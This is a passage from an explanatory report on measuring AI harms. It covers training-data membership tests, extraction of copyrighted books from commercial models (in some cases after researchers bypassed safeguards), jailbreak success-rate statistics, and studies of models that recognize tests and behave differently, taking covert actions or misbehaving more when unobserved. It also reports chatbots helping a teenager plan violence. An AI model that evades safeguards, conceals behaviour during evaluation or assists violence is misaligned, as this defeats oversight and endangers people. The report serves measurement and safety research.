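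The simplest substitute is to measure the loss on articles published after the developer finished collecting data. The model can't have trained on those, so any that the test flags are false positives. But newer articles describe newer events and may cover different topics, which alone could make the older article easier to predict. A more basic problem is that the false-positive rate on newer articles may differ from the rate on the disputed article. Suppose that half of all models trained without the disputed article would have a low loss on it, while every model would have a high loss on the newer articles. The test would then wrongly flag the disputed article for half of the models trained without it, yet the false-positive rate measured on the newer articles would be zero.

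Some researchers therefore compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff date. One study did this with scientific papers and OpenLLaMA, a model with a cutoff in February 2023. Using such a narrow period reduces the differences between the two groups, but the method works only for texts published close to the cutoff. The developer may also have collected that kind of text long before the cutoff. In that case, none of the suspected papers were in the training data, even if the developer used hundreds of older ones. The official date may also be wrong, since OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data came from after its stated cutoff.

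The third substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues test this idea with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of her books from its data but keeps Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan pages. The resulting model will still predict the published text better than the Leo Osborne version, because those pages are about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novel. Similarly, some authors who sued OpenAI cited a chatbot's ability to summarize their books, but a chatbot could learn to do this from pages about the books alone.

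The argument doesn't apply when researchers control the training, because they can leave items out and measure the false-positive rate directly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of this question using the OLMo 2 models. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a low rate on one model and dataset is weak evidence about the rate on a commercial model.

### Marked text and other accepted proofs

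Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof because none requires an estimate of how a retrained model would behave. The first is a canary, a random string that a publisher hides in a web page before a developer collects it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article. Later it measures the model's loss on that number and on 9,999 other numbers that it could equally well have chosen. If the model never trained on the canary, the real number is no more likely than any other to have one of the 100 lowest losses. The chance of a false accusation is therefore at most 100 in 10,000, or 1%. In general:

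false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of strings the publisher could have chosen and k is how close to the top of the ranking the real one must be. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere, which avoids the Harry Potter problem.

A watermark spreads the random choice through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software that generates the text uses green words slightly more often. In one example, a passage contained 28 green words when ordinary writing would have about 9. A count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. A model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to use the green words too. Zhang and colleagues report that a test can detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text has the watermark.

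The third way to prove that a model trained on a text is to get it to reproduce a long passage word for word. A news report can continue in an enormous number of ways, so a model that produces the real continuation for several sentences has almost certainly trained on it. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because no other answer is as likely. If investigators try 1,000 prompts and a trillion continuations are equally plausible, the chance of a false positive is roughly one in a billion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal plausibility is a simplifying assumption and that nobody can count the possible continuations exactly.

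Canaries and watermarks don't help someone who published a novel without them in 1998. Of the three proofs, only a long verbatim passage is available for most existing works, and only if the model has retained one.

Later work has proposed a weaker but more achievable goal. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the problem to testing texts one at a time. Its method instead selects a set of suspected texts and limits the share of false identifications among them. With a limit of 5%, a list of 200 texts would include about 10 false identifications on average. Such a list could support a claim that a company used much of a publisher's archive, but it wouldn't prove that the company used a particular article.

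Other research has made the test look less reliable. Before Zhang and colleagues wrote, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had shown that tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble a training item. They imagined an auditor accusing a company in court, and the company responding by showing how often the test fails on similar items. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) reports that tests remain unreliable even if a paraphrase of a training sentence counts as being in the data. A dishonest author could also plant text online that makes the test falsely indicate that a model trained on the author's work. Judging by its title, *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) also addresses the difficulty with close copies.

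### Books that models retained

Recovering a passage from a model shows that the model retained it and, if the passage is long enough, that it was in the training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights for memorization of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Retention therefore depends on both the model and the book, so a result for one famous novel is weak evidence about an obscure one.

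Commercial products are harder to study because safeguards may stop a model from repeating what it holds. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States, and mostly chose titles that Llama was known to have memorized. Their score is the share of a book that appears in the output in the right order and almost word for word. It counts only passages of at least 100 words, so a few lucky phrases add nothing. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

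| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

The researchers recovered more than 94% of four books, two of which were under copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the most successful attempts, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. A small percentage can still be a lot of text, since 4% of the Harry Potter novel is about 3,200 words.

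The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mainly reported the run that recovered the most. They call the results descriptive, in Chouldechova and colleagues' sense of the word. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the product refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started runs at later chapters, they found that it had memorized other text too. Because a refusal can hide memorized text, a low score is weak evidence that a model memorized little.

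A high score is much stronger evidence. Ahmed and colleagues had no list of the companies' training data, so they had to rule out other explanations for high scores. As a control, they tried to recover a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and couldn't recover it from any of them. They also did not count text that only resembled a book, so GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones* when it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot in different words. For most of the books, they claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data, because a model could have learned those passages from a source other than a complete copy.

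All four models are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product by the end of November 2025, although the method still worked on some of the tested systems that December. The study doesn't show how much text the models of late 2026 have retained.

Whether a model retains its training text matters most in copyright cases, where the copy itself may be the harm. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American judgments that training can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. But a German court ruled in a case against OpenAI that both a model's output and the text stored in it can be infringing copies, though that decision was under appeal. For most other harms, stored text is only a hazard, and someone still has to show what it leads the model to do.

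### Removing data to measure its effect

The clearest way to measure how training data affect a model is an ablation, in which researchers train the same model with and without some of the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether training a language model on less text about biological threats would reduce its knowledge of the subject.

The researchers made a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They then trained one model on the original data and others on filtered data. Each model had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and was trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). To reach that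 total with filtered data, the researchers repeated some of the remaining documents.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which a model judges each answer without seeing the others.

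| Test | Original data | Strongest filter | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | −7.60 |
| Threat-related biology, answers judged separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | −11.90 |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average | 56.05% | 55.53% | −0.52 |

On the multiple-choice test, the original model scored about 18 points above chance and the filtered model about 10, so the seemingly small drop removed roughly 42% of the advantage over guessing. On the harder version, the filtered model did no better than chance. General ability hardly changed. The average score fell by half a point, but three milder filters produced slightly higher averages than the original data, up to 57.88%, so the drop is no sign of real damage.

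An ablation supports a causal claim because the researchers chose what to remove and kept the design and the amount of training the same. But the claim applies only to the removed material as a whole. The filter was deliberately broad and removed much ordinary biology, so the experiment can't show which papers mattered, or whether any single paper did.

The filtered models also seem to lack the knowledge rather than merely withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore it by training the models further on related text, but the models largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens. A few hundred steps are often enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

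The result is about a model, and a product built on that model could behave differently. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. A product with web search could therefore give answers that its model couldn't give alone. O'Brien and colleagues add that the uplift would probably be limited, since a person could use the search tool without the model, as in the internet-only baseline.

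Removing bad text doesn't always make a model safer. When other researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of what the model has to learn. Precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove them. Being rude or going along with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may even need examples of bad behavior to learn to resist it. They offer this explanation as speculation, but the conflicting results alone are a reason not to infer a model's behavior from a list of its training data.

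O'Brien and colleagues also note that their models handle only text, are much weaker than frontier models, and were not trained to follow instructions as chatbots are. They add that their questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Running a separate ablation for each of a billion documents would take an impossible amount of compute. Influence functions approximate the results with less compute by using the finished model to estimate how its behavior would change if a given document had counted slightly less in training. Grosse and colleagues applied them to large language models in a 2023 paper, *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions*.

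A toy model that predicts house prices by averaging ten past sales illustrates the calculation. Nine houses sold for $100,000 and one for $200,000, so the model predicts $110,000. Retraining without the expensive house would lower the prediction by $10,000, to $100,000. The influence estimate approximates this change without retraining the model. It is the prediction minus the expensive house's price, −$90,000, divided by the ten sales, which gives −$9,000.

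For a language model, the calculation has the same form but uses two more complicated quantities, the gradient and the curvature. The gradient measures how each parameter would have to change to make the document easier to predict. The curvature measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. Researchers combine the two to estimate how removing the document would change the parameters, and how that would change a particular answer. They can't calculate the full curvature for billions of parameters, so they approximate it.

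The estimates become less accurate when many documents have the same effect. Suppose five of the ten houses had sold for $200,000 and five for $100,000, and the model predicted $150,000. Removing all five expensive houses would lower the prediction by $50,000, but the five influence estimates add up to only −$25,000. Influence scores are therefore useful for finding documents worth investigating, but answering a question about a whole subject, such as the one in "Deep Ignorance", still requires an ablation.

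Outsiders cannot run ablations or use influence functions on a closed frontier model. An ablation requires the full training data, the training procedure and the money to train the model again. Even the small models in "Deep Ignorance" took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations each to train. Influence functions do not require retraining, but researchers need the model's weights to calculate the gradients and the training documents to score. Ahmed and colleagues received only text from the four commercial products, without even the probabilities the models gave to each word.

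If a model's weights are published but its training data are secret, a researcher can calculate a score for a suspected document, but the score shows the effect of removing that document only if it was in the data. Outsiders can also train small models on public data and argue that similar data would affect a frontier model in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how the effects of filtering training data change as models get larger, so for now only the developer could test the outsiders' argument directly.

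## Scoring a model's answers to test prompts

People who can't inspect a model's training data can still send it test prompts and count the harmful answers, as the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) have done with chatbots. The result is often an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. These rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers calculate them in different ways, and the choice of method can affect the rate more than the choice of model.

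### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll is an estimate of how a whole country would vote. To define that probability, researchers have to specify:

- a distribution of harmful requests, meaning which requests matter and how often each one comes up
- a criterion of success, meaning which answers count as harmful
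- the conditions of the test, such as what the tester knows about the system and how many tries the tester gets

The underlying probability is the chance that, under those conditions, the model's answer to a request drawn from the distribution meets the criterion. The test uses a list of prompts to approximate the distribution and a judge to approximate the criterion. If a company prohibits help with fraud, for example, the criterion might be how an expert on the company's policy would rule after reading each answer. A language model that scores the answers approximates the expert's rulings at lower cost.

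Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of probability, and each must estimate it accurately.

### One try or the best of fifty

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually counts requests rather than attempts. A researcher may try each request many times and count it as a success if any of the tries worked. If a request succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is:

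1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%

The same model could therefore score 5% in one study and 92% in another, and both figures can be correct. The 5% is closer to what a person who asks once would encounter, and the 92% is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, provided the attacker can tell which answer is useful.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a well-known study of Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 89% for a new method of attack and 31% for an established one. The researchers collected 392 answers to each request with the new method and scored the most promising one, but they scored only a single answer with the established method. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once, so the higher rate doesn't show that the new method is more effective.

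Another study gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries, but sent each plain request only once as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method succeeded for 88% of requests and the baseline for 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, using a setting that made the answers more varied, at least one try succeeded for 83% of requests. The judges weren't identical, so the 88% and 83% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from the extra tries.

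Readers can't calculate a model's best-of-many success rate from its average single-try rate alone. Suppose two models both have a single-try rate of 5%. With the first, every request succeeds 5% of the time. With the second, one request in 20 always succeeds and the others never do. If a request counts as a success when any of 50 tries works, the first model scores about 92% and the second still scores 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments, where the single-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings while the best-of-49 rate rose considerably. Readers can calculate both rates when researchers publish the result of every try for every request.

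### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

The study of 17 methods used 160 prompts that its researchers wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first plain request, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocuous. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. Yet the study had cited a success rate of over 80% in that category as a failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow the policy.

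A model that answers such questions may simply be more useful than one that refuses them. A test made up of such questions would give its best safety score to a model that refused everything.

The mix of harmful prompts in a test can determine which model looks safer. Suppose model X complies with 30% of requests about fraud and 5% of requests about weapons, while model Y complies with 10% and 15%. If the test has equal numbers of each, X complies with 17.5% of all prompts and Y with 12.5%. If four-fifths of the prompts are about weapons, X complies with 10% and Y with 14%. Neither mix is right in general, so researchers have to say whose requests their prompts represent.

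### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a fairly accurate judge distorts a comparison when true rates are low. Suppose that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 scores two models whose true rates of harmful answers are 2% and 4%:

| Share of all answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful and flagged | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4.9% | 4.8% |
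| Observed rate | 6.7% | 8.4% |

Model B is twice as likely to give a harmful answer, but its observed rate is only a quarter higher. If the judge's accuracy is known, this formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A, that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which is 2%. For model B, it is 0.034 ÷ 0.85, or 4%.

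Lee and colleagues recommend this formula, but small errors in the estimate of the judge's accuracy can change the corrected rate substantially. Model A's corrected rate falls to 0.8% if researchers estimate the specificity at 0.94 instead of 0.95, and rises to 3.1% if they estimate it at 0.96. An estimate based on 100 harmless answers could easily be off by two percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, then choosing the remaining answers to label so that the confidence interval is as narrow as possible. For a rare harm, that means labeling mostly harmless answers, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

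The difference between two models' rates can be easier to estimate than either rate. The observed rates for A and B differ by 1.7 points, and dividing by 0.85 gives the true difference of 2 points. A small error in the judge's estimated specificity shifts both corrected rates by about the same amount, so it barely changes the difference. The correction only works if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers.

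Fiedler, whose biology example showed how badly that assumption can fail, also tested it in simulations with a poor judge and two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. When the judge was much more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's, applying the same correction to both gave a worse estimate of the gap than making no correction.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different rates of harm for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study in which the judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for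 harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

### How often judges are wrong

Researchers sometimes check their automated judge against human labels, and these checks show that a judge can overstate or understate harm. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other audio, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. With that judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give one about 14% of the time. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) mostly made the opposite error. In a sample of 270 answers, it missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 others, so the study's raw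 rates were probably too low.

Ignoring the judge's errors makes confidence intervals misleading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly split real data into a sample for checking the judge and a sample for testing the model. For some combinations of judge and model, the interval around the uncorrected score never contained the true value. The standard correction produced intervals that contained it, but they could be more than 75 percentage points wide, too wide for comparing two models.

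The most discouraging audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, automated judges did little better than chance. One judge agreed with the human labels on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, compared with up to 58% for a larger Gemma model. The researchers labeled only answers that another automated judge had flagged, so the judges would do much better on a full set, which includes many obvious refusals. But flagged answers matter most for an attack success rate, because only they count as successes.

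Repeated tries make false alarms more likely. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's specificity is 0.95. If researchers collect 50 answers to each request and count a success when the judge flags any of them, the model will appear to fail on 92% of requests, and every one of those failures will be the judge's mistake. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, so the actual figure would probably be lower. But in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that relied on many tries had the highest reported success rate and the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper suggests collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helped less, because they sometimes all made the same mistake.

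People also disagree about what the judge should look for. Two human raters in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) labeled 240 answers and, after settling their disagreements, still classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, two automated judges matched the human label 103 and 102 times. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automated judges had disagreed, so these figures are worse than a random sample would give. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model partly complied, or if it tried to comply but gave instructions that wouldn't work. That criterion may suit a study of whether safeguards hold, but it would exaggerate how much useful help an attacker gets.

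### When a test finds no harmful answers

If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 tests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no harmful answers in 100 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when p is about 0.03, so any rate up to about 3% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 3% rate, a million similar requests would produce about 30,000 harmful answers.

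When a large number of tests produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. This calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 90% of them, the limit for 100 tests rises from about 3% to about 3.3%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the requests that matter. Sending ten prompts ten times each provides less information than sending 100 different prompts.

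A model that fails none of 100 tests isn't clearly safer than one that fails three. If the two were equally safe, three failures would all fall on the same model about a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

### What else has to be equal

Even with the same prompts, the same number of tries and a well-checked judge, researchers can compare the wrong models if they identify them only by product name, because the model behind a name can change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. A comparison should therefore give each model's exact version and test date, and researchers should test the models at about the same time.

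Researchers also need to decide whether they are comparing products or bare models. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested one open model in two setups. In one, the developer hosted the model, with the developer's filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on. In the other, another company hosted the published weights, with both switched off. This design shows how the model behaves in two realistic settings, but it can't show whether the filter, the reasoning or the host caused a difference, because all three changed together.

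Other settings include the developer's hidden instructions, the randomness of the answers and the maximum length. One study found that success rates fell as models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's scoring caused the drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. For tests of dangerous knowledge, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends using consistent prompts and asking the same question in several ways. It also recommends separating refusals from lack of ability, because a model that can answer but refuses may become dangerous if someone removes its safeguards.

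A comparison of chatbots in English is weak evidence about how they respond to people who write in Hindi. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about intelligence tests, where scores may not be comparable if some of the children don't speak the language of the test. If researchers translate the prompts, they also have to check the judge's accuracy in each language.

Conversation length can change the result even if the model's behavior stays constant. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the share of 20-answer conversations with at least one harmful answer will be about 18%. A model's behavior may also change over a long exchange, which single-message tests can't detect.

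It is harder to equalize the effort that testers put into each system. If researchers develop their prompts on model X and then reuse them on model Y, they have searched for X's weaknesses but not for Y's. In a report on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic acknowledges that failure rates may differ across models partly because it did not find the set-up most likely to produce a similar failure in each one. Studies can treat models equally by giving them all the same prompts, which suits a comparison of ordinary use, or by giving testers the same time to adapt to each model, which suits a comparison of resistance to determined attackers.

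### Models that recognize tests

All these precautions rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose two models would both comply with 10% of one kind of harmful request from real users, but always refuse when they recognize a test. If the first recognizes 80% of the tests and the second 20%, their measured compliance rates would be 2% and 8%. The first would look four times safer, even though both comply equally often with such requests from real users.

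Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The weakest models scored 0.76 and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.89. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest.

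These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test without being asked, assuming it answers honestly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that a model's ability to recognize a test varies independently of its ability to act on that recognition. A high score is therefore a reason to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, but the score alone doesn't show that it does.

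The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more after Anthropic weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

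These results can both be right, since they concern different models and different kinds of behavior. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and removing the statement would then leave the recognition in place. The kind of test the model suspects seems to matter too. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. Test recognition can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer, and no single correction would work for every model.

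Some evaluators have already been unable to reach a conclusion because models recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's report on the model, says that strong test recognition was one of the reasons. In May, Apollo Research said that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition the group had observed.

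Evaluators can measure both how a model behaves in a test and whether it recognizes the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the scenarios from real use. If two models differ widely in how well they recognize a test, a difference in their harm scores is weak evidence about how they would treat real users. Experiments that suppress this recognition inside the model provide stronger evidence, but they require access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

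## What published comparisons of chatbots and agents found

Several tests published in 2026 compared commercial chatbots and agents by what they did when a user or a task invited harm. A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN supports a rough ranking of some of the chatbots it covered. A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) shows that four leading platforms can all fail, but it can't show which is worst.

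### Ten chatbots and a teenager planning violence

CCDH and CNN published their results in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and, in November and December 2025, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

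The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that the researchers wrote 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland. The scenarios included school attacks, political assassinations and bombings. In each conversation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a weapon. The researchers ran each conversation twice, which gave 72 answers to the requests for practical help from each chatbot, and 720 from all ten.

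Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Across all the chatbots, US accounts received help in 76% of answers and a refusal in 20%. The other 4% neither helped nor refused, so a chatbot's help rate can't be calculated exactly from its refusal rate.

ASIS International gives help rates for Perplexity and Meta AI, and HuffPost Greece's *Έρευνα* gives refusal rates for My AI and Claude. The table converts these rates to counts and adds two sets of 95% confidence intervals. One set treats all 72 answers as independent, and the other treats each scenario as a single observation.

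| Chatbot | Published rate | Answers out of 72 | Interval with 72 independent answers | Interval with 18 independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% | 72 | 95–100% | 82–100% |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% | 70 | 90–99% | 78–100% |
| My AI | Refused in 54% | 39 | 43–65% | 33–74% |
| Claude | Refused in 68% | 49 | 57–78% | 45–85% |

The true uncertainty probably lies between the two sets, because the two runs of each conversation aren't fully independent.

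Even the wider intervals separate Claude from Perplexity. Claude refused 49 times, so it could have helped in at most 23 of its 72 answers (32%), while Perplexity helped every time. But Claude and My AI are hard to tell apart by their refusals. If both were equally likely to refuse, a gap of at least this size would arise by chance roughly 10% of the time, even if each chatbot's 72 answers were independent. Perplexity and Meta AI differ by only two answers.

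The headline figure of eight in ten also depends on using half as the cutoff. With three fewer refusals, My AI would no longer have refused most of the time. The study is good evidence that Claude was safer than Perplexity or Meta AI in these scenarios in late 2025, but it doesn't support an exact ranking of all ten.

### What the ten-chatbot test measured

Many of the requests would be harmless from another user, such as a parent who might want a map of a school or a cook who might ask where to buy knives. When a tester asked Claude about buying knives in Dublin, it refused and cited the earlier questions about revenge, stabbings and a particular school. The test therefore mostly measured whether a chatbot connected a request with the user's earlier messages, which is a different skill from withholding dangerous technical knowledge.

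All 720 answers came from violent scenarios, so the study can't show how often each chatbot would wrongly refuse an ordinary user. Researchers could measure that by sending the same requests after harmless opening messages. The best chatbot would refuse the requests only after the violent messages.

Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, while ChatGPT helped more than half the time. Gizmodo describes My AI as a ChatGPT wrapper, meaning that Snapchat built it on OpenAI's technology. If that is right, the difference may come from Snapchat's instructions and filters, or from the version of the model it used. ChatGPT's result is therefore a poor guide to how another company's product will behave, even if that product runs on an OpenAI model.

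The choice of measure also affects which chatbot looks worst. Perplexity helped most often, but The Indian Express reports that CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it encouraged violence in seven instances. It also helped plan the violence in six of them. Character.AI lets users talk to fictional characters, and the testers used one from the series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Another character might have answered differently. In one case, a notice that the product had filtered the content appeared only after the chatbot had suggested violence.

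Combining help and encouragement into a single score requires a judgment about how much worse encouragement is, which counts of answers can't settle. Suppose a chatbot gets one penalty point for each helpful answer and extra points for each encouraging one. Perplexity would have 72 points, assuming it never encouraged violence. Character.AI helped in more than half of its answers, so it would have at least 37 points before the extra penalty for its seven encouraging answers. It would certainly be worst if that penalty were more than five points per answer, since 37 + 7 × 5 = 72. With a smaller penalty, the order would depend on exactly how often Character.AI helped.

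ASIS International reports that Claude discouraged users in 76% of its answers, or about 55 of 72. That is six more than it refused, so it must have discouraged some users without refusing them outright. For a teenager in distress, a warning and a helpline number might matter more than whether the chatbot also names a shop.

Encouragement may matter most to someone who has a grievance but no plan. A chatbot could reinforce that grievance even while refusing to name a weapon. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes Elevate, a benchmark that tested 11 chatbots for their risk of radicalizing such people. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attack on Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, developed the benchmark. CCDH's testers asked about targets and weapons within four messages, so their study provides little evidence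 of how a chatbot might influence someone over weeks.

### The companies' replies to CCDH

Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, according to Gizmodo, while Google and OpenAI said newer models were already in place. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. The results may therefore not reflect how the products on sale in March 2026 compare, but they still describe what the chatbots did a few months earlier. CCDH could check the claimed improvements by resending the same messages. It would also need some new scenarios, because a company could fix its chatbot's responses to the published ones without improving the product more generally.

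Google also replied that the answers contained nothing that a user couldn't find in a library or on the open web. This is an argument about marginal risk, with internet search as the baseline. It has some force for a school map or a list of shops, which a search engine would also provide, but less for encouragement, because a search engine doesn't urge users to attack a particular person. It also leaves out what a chatbot could do better than a search engine, such as noticing that a 13-year-old has moved from talking about bullying to talking about weapons and suggesting that he get help.

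Both sides could therefore be right. The chatbots may have added little to what a determined attacker could already find, and they may still have failed a child by lacking the safeguards a better product would have, meant to stop them. The study measured the chatbots' answers, so it can't show how many teenagers have such conversations or whether any of them went on to hurt someone.

### Comparing versions of one product

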